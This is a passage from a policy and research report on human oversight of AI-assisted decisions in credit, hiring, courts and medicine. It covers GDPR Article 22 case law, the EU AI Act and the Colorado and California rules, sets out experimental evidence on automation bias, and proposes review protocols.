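The score was therefore an automated decision in itself, even if a bank employee later signed the refusal. The judges worried that people would otherwise be unable to get their scores explained, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a score that didn't count as a decision, and the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

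The result depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If lenders had often overridden it, the same score might not have counted as a decision. So a reviewer who always agrees with a score may bring the case under Article 22 rather than exempt it.

### Would a hiring score or a clinical score count?

The phrase "in almost all cases" works for loans, because banks approve many applicants, but it works badly for hiring, where most applicants are rejected anyway. An employer that interviews ten of 2,400 applicants rejects 99.6% of them, so even applicants given low scores by a random number generator would be rejected in almost all cases.

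A better test is to compare how often applicants with low and high scores get interviews. If a recruiter picks ten people from the top 100 and never opens the other 2,300 applications, the score has determined the outcome for those 2,300. A court would find it harder to call the ranking decisive on shorter lists, where recruiters also pick some low-ranked people (section 6), though the ranking may well have kept others from getting an interview.

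SCHUFA calculates scores for its own business and sells them to banks, whereas a hiring vendor often processes applications on the employer's instructions. This difference could matter because the employer is then legally responsible for both the score and the rejection, which narrows the gap in legal protection that worried the CJEU. But it would be odd if a score counted as a decision when an employer bought it from an agency and not when the employer's own software produced it.

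Whether a clinical risk score counts as an automated decision depends on what clinicians do with it. The pathologists in section 8 ended up about halfway between their own estimates and the AI's, so the AI influenced their final estimates but didn't determine them. But if a hospital offers a scan only to patients with a risk score above 0.3, and doctors almost never make exceptions, a score of 0.29 effectively determines that a patient won't get the scan. The GDPR is also stricter about automated decisions that use health data, and requires either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

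This test offers little protection to people harmed by partial deference. A pathologist who moves halfway towards the AI's bad estimate can still send a patient for the wrong treatment, and Article 22 probably wouldn't apply. The patient or applicant would also need to know how often staff override the score, and usually only the hospital or employer has those records.

### What must an explanation contain?

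In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of the resulting judgment, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain which of her personal data it used and how, in a form she could understand. The information she had received suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had apparently rated her not creditworthy.

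Sending her the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested telling her how much different data would have changed the result. An employer could likewise tell an applicant that their score of 62 would have been 74 with three years of experience instead of one. If the applicant's CV does list three years, the software has misread it. But such an explanation doesn't show whether the score predicts job performance.

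A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because it calls its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is more than US applicants can currently expect, but the right to an explanation covers only decisions under Article 22. If a recruiter gave the score real weight but also read the CV, the applicant probably would not have that right.

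In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 to let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act largely avoids the problem with "solely" because its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems even if a person makes the final decision. A developer can argue that a system on the Act's high-risk list is exempt because it only does minor preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people, as a tool that scores job applicants does.

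Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even physicians trained in AI did much worse when given wrong suggestions in the Lahore trial (section 8). Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

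Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and, in most listed uses, tell people that a high-risk system is being used to help decide their case. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in an adverse decision and the main reasons for it. Unlike the right in the Austrian case, this right covers decisions that a human made on the basis of an AI output.

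| Setting | Which systems are high-risk | Explanation under Article 86 | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Those intended to help judges research or apply the law | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Employers | Those intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | AI devices, or AI safety components, that need outside assessment | No, unless the use is also on the Act's list, as emergency triage is | 2 August 2028 |

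Whether the Act covers a court's use of AI depends a lot on what the developer intended the tool for. The Act would cover a tool like JudgeGPT if European judges used it, but it is much less clear that it covers a judge asking an ordinary chatbot about a point of law.

Article 14 requires two people to separately verify a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for police. Article 26 forbids police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on such a match. The word "solely" causes the same problem here as before, because police in Robert Dillon's case (section 5) could have argued that the photo lineup gave them a second basis, even though it mostly repeated the match.

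The dates in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July. According to National Law Review, the duties for AI in employment and law enforcement would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. If a vendor first sold a hiring tool before December 2027, employers can keep using it without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

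Article 86 formally began to apply in August 2026 because the amendments did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027, so probably few people will be able to use it before then.

The Act's duties for medical devices may be reduced before they take effect. The amended Act requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing device law gives equal protection and can replace duties such as those in Article 14. The Commission can't use this power to remove a hospital's duties under Article 26. The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's first annex, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*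 (2025). Most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to products in that section. The July amendments moved machinery there but not medical devices.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive helps people physically injured by an AI product. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the evidence is too technical, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. A doctor's mistake in accepting the output does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, though the developer may try to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital. The directive does not help rejected job applicants, because it does not cover discrimination by itself or lost income without an injury.

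### Colorado and California

Two US states, Colorado and California, have rules on automated decisions that apply across several sectors from 1 January 2027. In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repealed and replaced the state's broader 2024 AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted at the time that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law. California's rules come from its privacy regulator and are separate from the employment regulations in section 7.

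| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| When a person is involved | The law applies if the output affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor | The rules don't apply if a person who understands the output weighs it with other information and can change the decision |
| Notice | Before the tool influences a decision | Before the business uses the tool |
| Explanation | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | On request |
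| Correction | Wrong personal data, but not scores or predictions | Wrong personal data |
| Appeal | Review by a person, if "commercially reasonable" | A right to opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to a person. Some hiring tools are exempt from both |

The first row matters most for deference. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that California's definition leaves out systems whose outputs get meaningful human review, while Colorado has no blanket exclusion for them. Businesses in California therefore benefit from doing real review, but they judge for themselves whether their review is good enough. An applicant who gets no notice is unlikely to find out that the business judged wrongly.

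Colorado's main difficulty is deciding when an output is more than a trivial factor. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a 26 October hearing on draft rules, and the Byte Back (2026) law blog describes two tests on which the office sought comments. The first depends on whether the decision matches the output and whether the person saw the output and the original evidence before deciding. The second gives more weight to whether the person had the expertise and authority to decide, and whether other information played a much larger part than the output. In Byte Back's view, the second would make it easier for businesses to escape the law.

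The first test seems better because it is based on what the person did, and someone with expertise and authority can still copy the output. But a match between the decision and the output is weak evidence of copying by itself, because the person may have reached the same answer alone (section 1). It is more informative to know whether the person saw the evidence and formed a view before seeing the output.

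Colorado also defines the review that a person can request after an adverse outcome. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and be someone who "does not default to the system output". The draft rules would add that the reviewer should be independent of the first decision-maker where feasible, be free from pressure by managers, and not use automated decision tools for the review. These conditions are sensible, but a regulator could check whether a reviewer used these tools far more easily than whether the reviewer defaulted to the system output. To judge the latter, the regulator would need to know how often reviewers change decisions and how often they should have changed them.

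The law has large gaps. It exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees, and most health providers and health insurers except when they act as employers. It doesn't list policing or court decisions among the areas it covers. It also leaves out tools that only summarise or draft information for a person to review. If such a tool wrongly reports that an applicant has no nursing licence, and the recruiter rejects her without opening the CV, the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply.

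Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure and review duties, and usually must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the law's many exemptions and its lack of a right to sue. People can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and courts must then divide fault between developer and deployer. A contract can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, which limits the cost-shifting described in section 9.

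### Does requiring human oversight do more harm than good?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, such as spotting a system's errors and correcting its bias. He also argues that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools, because agencies can answer any objection by saying that a person will check the output. He proposes that agencies show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use it. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm.

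Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, is more concerned with the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person overseeing an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, that person takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the confused pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

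Supporters of human sign-off can reply that appeals and sanctions need a responsible person. Mike Sethi had signed the brief in *Lnu v. Blanche*, so the Ninth Circuit could suspend him without establishing who had used AI. Derek Mobley had no such signature to rely on, and needed 17 months to get a ruling that he could sue Workday.

This reply is strongest when the signer can check the output. Steven Schwartz and Heather Hersh could have looked up the cases they cited, so it would be wrong to call them crumple zones. A rule that excused them because people tend to trust machines would remove a good reason to check.

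Green's argument is strongest for scores, because a recruiter who can't check a score doesn't make it more reliable by signing. It is a weaker argument for removing people, and Green himself objects to relying on untested oversight, not to human judgment. Physicians in the Lahore trial were still right in most cases where the AI suggestion was wrong, and in the bail trial in section 4, replacing the judge with the score alone gave worse results.

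Elish's concern applies best to reviewers who could in principle catch an error but don't have the time or information. A clinician who must approve 30 AI-drafted notes at the end of a shift is in this position, especially if the vendor's contract requires a clinician to review every output. The clinician signs the notes, even though the hospital set the workload and chose the tool.

Appeals and sanctions require somebody to answer for the decision, but that doesn't have to be the person who signed it. Judge Castel fined the law firm in *Mata* along with its two lawyers. A court could hold reviewers responsible for errors they had the time, information and authority to catch, and the organisation responsible for the rest. The organisation would have to show how long reviewers had for each case, what they could see and how often they overrode the tool, because otherwise it could blame the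 person who signed.

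## Which safeguards reduce mistaken deference?

Warnings, explanations, accountability and training have each reduced mistaken deference in some experiments and failed in others. Checking an output against its source should be more dependable, because the reviewer doesn't have to suspect an error first. But this works only for statements of fact, not for judgments such as whether a job candidate is suitable. Human review can also make decisions worse if the reviewer rejects too many correct outputs.

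### When does review improve accuracy?

Let an AI be right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrides a share *w* of its right answers. The share of right decisions after review is

$$a(1-w) + (1-a)c$$

Without review it would be *a*. Review therefore helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, which means

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The table shows the accuracy after review by someone who catches half of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.5).

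| Right answers wrongly overridden (*w*) | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.9% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 86.0% | 89.6% |

With the 90%-accurate AI, this reviewer does more good than harm if they override fewer than about one in 18 correct answers. With the 99%-accurate AI, the limit is about one in 200. A reviewer who overrides 2% of correct answers therefore reduces errors with the 90% AI but makes them two and a half times as common with the 99% AI.

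The calculation assumes that someone reviews every case, that *c* and *w* stay the same as the AI improves, and that all mistakes are equally harmful. Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which weakens the case for review. Differences in harm can make it much stronger. For example, one missed cancer might be as bad as 20 unnecessary scans. If the AI's errors are missed cancers and a wrong override leads only to an unnecessary scan, the reviewer of the 99% AI can override up to 10% of its right answers and still do more good than harm.

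Reviewers in experiments often lose more accuracy by rejecting an AI's right answers than they gain by correcting its errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. To improve on its accuracy, people had to correct its errors at more than three times the rate at which they rejected its right answers. Those who saw only its overall verdict, in some cases with an explanation, corrected 41.9% of its errors but rejected 30.2% of its right answers. They were right about 63% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI.

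Medical training did not prevent participants from rejecting correct AI answers in Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues' *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). The 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. While the AI was right 90% of the time, they were right 81% of the time. Even if they caught none of its errors, they must have rejected its right answer in at least 9% of cases.

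### The trial of warnings

Researchers designed a follow-up to the Lahore trial described in section 8 to test whether warnings help physicians reject wrong advice. According to the follow-up's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians with at least ten hours of training in using language models get about 75 minutes to work through six written cases. Each case comes with a recommendation that ChatGPT-5.1 produced in advance, and the researchers plant serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

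One group sees the recommendations as plain text. The other also sees two warnings:

- **The model's record.** The top of the panel shows ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests.
- **A colour for each recommendation.** Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in it, and the average sets the colour. Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests, orange that it is higher but under 100%, and green that it is 100%.

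The registration sets a target of 50 physicians but contains no results, so it isn't evidence that the warnings work.

The trial also shows both warnings to the same group, so a higher score wouldn't show which one helped. Nor would it show whether the warnings made physicians reject more of the right recommendations. Half of the trial's recommendations are wrong, so a warning raises accuracy if it increases *c* by more than it increases *w*. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the increase in *c* would have to be more than nine times the increase in *w*. Warnings that raise accuracy in the trial could therefore lower it in a clinic where the AI is right more often.

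### How the colours could mislead

If the rating turned red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, and half of all recommendations were wrong, as in the trial, 88% of the red ones would be wrong. That share would fall to 44% if the AI were wrong in 10% of cases, and to about 7% if it were wrong in 1%. Physicians who keep finding that red recommendations are right may start to ignore the colour, as hospital staff probably did with Epic's sepsis alerts.

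Conversely, a wrong recommendation can get a green or orange rating when the rating models share the mistake. One of the three rating models is GPT-5.1, which also wrote the recommendations. Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

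Getting the same answer from a model repeatedly is also weak evidence that the answer is right. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), students asked GPT-4.1, an older model, each of a set of hard science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

The trial is likely to overstate how useful the colours would be in practice, because the researchers plant the errors. GPT-5.1 can often flag a planted error because it would have given a different answer, but it is much less likely to flag a mistake that it would make again.

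People also take agreement between AI assessments as a sign that the AI is right. Some participants in the used-car experiment saw two separate assessments, one based on photographs and one on the car's specifications. Both came from the same model, and the AI was equally accurate whether or not they agreed. When the assessments agreed, showing them made people accept more of the right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but correct fewer errors (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

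The wording of the accuracy figure may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants classify images of fictitious tissue samples with a biased AI. Telling participants the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. In a later experiment, a general warning about errors and bias gave some protection, but people who used the AI with this warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

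### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick acceptance of an AI output, for example by making people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Earlier research gives it some support. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), asking users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than standard explanations did, though users often found the most effective designs frustrating.

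Results in medicine are worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forms of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a trial without AI in which a debiasing exercise did not improve physicians' diagnoses, although the physicians believed it worked.

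Schlicker and colleagues tested whether making a decision before seeing the AI's answer reduces mistaken deference. Half of their participants classified each heart sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0% over four blocks of ten recordings. Deciding first did not improve participants' accuracy overall. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, those who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

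The participants who decided first gave initial answers that were about as accurate as before, but they then abandoned correct ones. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in earlier tests, and they seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable. A collapse to 0% accuracy is unusual, and the sound and picture in the last block came from different recordings, so a real malfunction might affect doctors differently.

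Deciding first is therefore a poor safeguard if nobody looks at what happens next. It is still useful for measuring deference, as section 8 described, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may also help preserve clinicians' skills.

### When do explanations help?

An explanation can help people find an error or just make the AI more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Two experiments fit this pattern. One, from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Its published figures imply that the AI answered 60% of them correctly.

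| Task and display | Errors corrected (*c*) | Right answers rejected (*w*) | Accuracy after review | Accuracy if copying the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, no explanation | 40.0% | 30.1% | 62% | 75% |
| Used cars, explanation | 37.7% | 25.4% | 65% | 75% |
| LSAT, no explanation | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| LSAT, explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% | 60% |

Explanations raised accuracy in both tasks. With the cars, this was because people accepted more of the AI's advice, which was usually right, and not because they got better at finding its errors. With the LSAT questions, people both accepted more of the advice and got better at finding errors, and they ended up more accurate than the AI.

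The results probably differ because readers could check the LSAT explanations more easily than the car-price explanations. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. The car-price explanations described how the AI had assessed the car but added no new evidence about it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. A legal research tool that quotes the relevant passage of a real judgment gives the lawyer something to check, but a hiring tool that explains a score by saying that the applicant "shows leadership" gives the recruiter nothing to check.

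Another approach is to show people the case against the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when people saw them only while their trust in the AI was high. Showing them every time helped less, possibly because people stopped reading them closely.

### Accountability and training

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors in a flight simulation if they knew in advance they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that, in a simulated combat task with 52 students, holding students accountable removed the extra errors that came with a less reliable aid.

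Accountability worked less well with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

*Check the box!* compared accountability with a warning in a hiring experiment. The 93 participants, mostly students, each chose five of ten applicants for two jobs, using a dashboard that misjudged three of the ten. The researchers told one group that the GDPR made them responsible for verifying the assessments and that they would have to justify their choices. This group checked no more than the control group. Another group, warned about system errors, opened more of the detailed pages (15 on average, compared with 8, in the first task).

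The warned group did not choose better applicants, but it rated its own decisions more highly. All the groups picked more than four of the five right applicants on average, so they had little room to improve. Still, an employer could easily mistake the extra clicks and confidence for better decisions.

The lawyers in section 2 filed invented cases even though they faced court sanctions, a much stronger threat than having to explain a choice to a researcher. Accountability seems most useful when people know what to check and have time to do it.

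Training has done better at reducing one kind of error, following an aid's wrong instructions. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs. Their monitoring aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. Students told only that they could verify its instructions followed an average of 3.8 of the six wrong ones. Those told to verify every instruction followed 3.3, and those also taught about omission and commission errors followed 2.6.

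Even the best-trained group followed over 40% of the wrong instructions, and none of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no detectable difference, nor did adding a second crew member. Two people looking at the same AI output don't necessarily both check it, since each may assume the other has. The evidence from professionals is similarly mixed. Training changed what Pakistani judges asked JudgeGPT to do (section 4), but physicians in the first Lahore trial often accepted wrong suggestions despite a 20-hour course.

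### Checks that do not depend on vigilance

A more reliable safeguard exposes errors even when nobody suspects them. Before a court accepts a filing, software can look up every citation in a legal database and search the cited decision for each quotation. These checks would have caught the invented cases in *Mata* and the false quotations in *Farris*. They would not catch a lawyer's misreading of a real case, so someone still has to read the cases that matter.

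Linking each claim to its source (section 1) makes claims drawn from files and recordings easier to check. A clinical note could link "allergic to aspirin" to the moment in the recording when the patient supposedly said so, and the clinician could check it in seconds. But a link may lead to a passage that doesn't support the claim, and links don't help readers notice facts the AI left out.

Planted errors test the reviewer instead of the AI. A hospital could add false statements to some draft notes from simulated consultations and count how many its clinicians correct, which gives *c*. It also needs notes known to be right, to measure *w*. A small test gives only a rough estimate of one person's correction rate. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Results pooled across a department are more useful, and they can show whether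 reviewers have enough time. Planted errors should never enter real records, because someone could forget to remove one.

Keeping the AI's draft with the signed version helps to trace errors (section 5) and shows how much reviewers change. If a department signs 99% of its drafts unchanged, its software may be excellent or its reviewers may be careless, and planting errors in some drafts would help it find out which.

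These checks suit some outputs much better than others.

| Output | Cheap check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citation or quotation | Look it up | Whether the case supports the argument |
| Name, date or allergy | Compare it with the file or recording | Facts missing from the draft, or errors in the source |
| Diagnosis | Sometimes a quick test or examination | Illnesses that only time or an expensive test reveals |
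| Candidate's suitability | None for one person | Whether the applicant would do the job well |
| Choice of sentence | None | How much weight each reason deserves |

### A protocol for three decisions

Decision-makers can follow the same protocol for a court order, a shortlist or a diagnosis. They check the facts, form a view without the AI's recommendation, compare the two, and keep a record. The times below are rough assumptions, and each organisation would have to measure its own.

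Before opening a draft court order, the judge writes down the ruling and the main reason for it (5 minutes). A clerk opens each of the 12 citations in a legal database, compares the quotations and attaches the pages (36 minutes). The clerk also attaches a page of the record for each of the 20 factual statements, including the names of parties and witnesses (20 minutes). The judge reads the three passages that most affect the result (15 minutes), and the court keeps the draft. This takes about an hour and a quarter in total, which is long for a routine order but far shorter than the new hearing Nimat Shahid needed because nobody had looked up two cases.

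**A shortlist.** In the example from section 6, reading all 2,400 applications would take 40 hours. Instead, the employer takes the 100 the tool ranked highest and a random 50 of the other 2,300, shuffles them together and hides the scores. A recruiter reads all 150 in two and a half hours and picks 20 to consider for interviews. Checking the facts the software extracted about those 20 takes another 40 minutes.

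The random 50 give a rough idea of how many good applicants the tool misses, but one round is not enough for a reliable estimate. Even if none of the 50 is worth interviewing, as many as 6% of the low-ranked applicants, or more than 130 people, could be worth interviewing. The employer should therefore combine the results of several rounds for similar jobs. It should also compare selection rates between groups.

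For a diagnosis, the doctor confirms that the AI has the right patient, symptoms and medicines (half a minute) and records a likely diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer (one minute). If the two diagnoses disagree, the doctor looks for a finding or test that would distinguish between them (five minutes). With 20 patients and four disagreements a day, this takes 50 minutes. A busy clinic could do it for a random fifth of its patients, which would take about ten minutes a day, and for any others where a mistake would be especially dangerous.

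When the doctor and the AI disagree on a diagnosis, the doctor should not automatically prefer either answer. If the clinic's records show that the AI is right much more often in such disagreements, the doctor should normally accept its diagnosis unless the information it received was wrong or a test contradicts it. In an emergency, the doctor should treat the patient before comparing the diagnoses. This protocol can't catch a mistake that the doctor and the AI share, so the doctor should also tell the patient which symptoms would mean that the diagnosis should be reconsidered.
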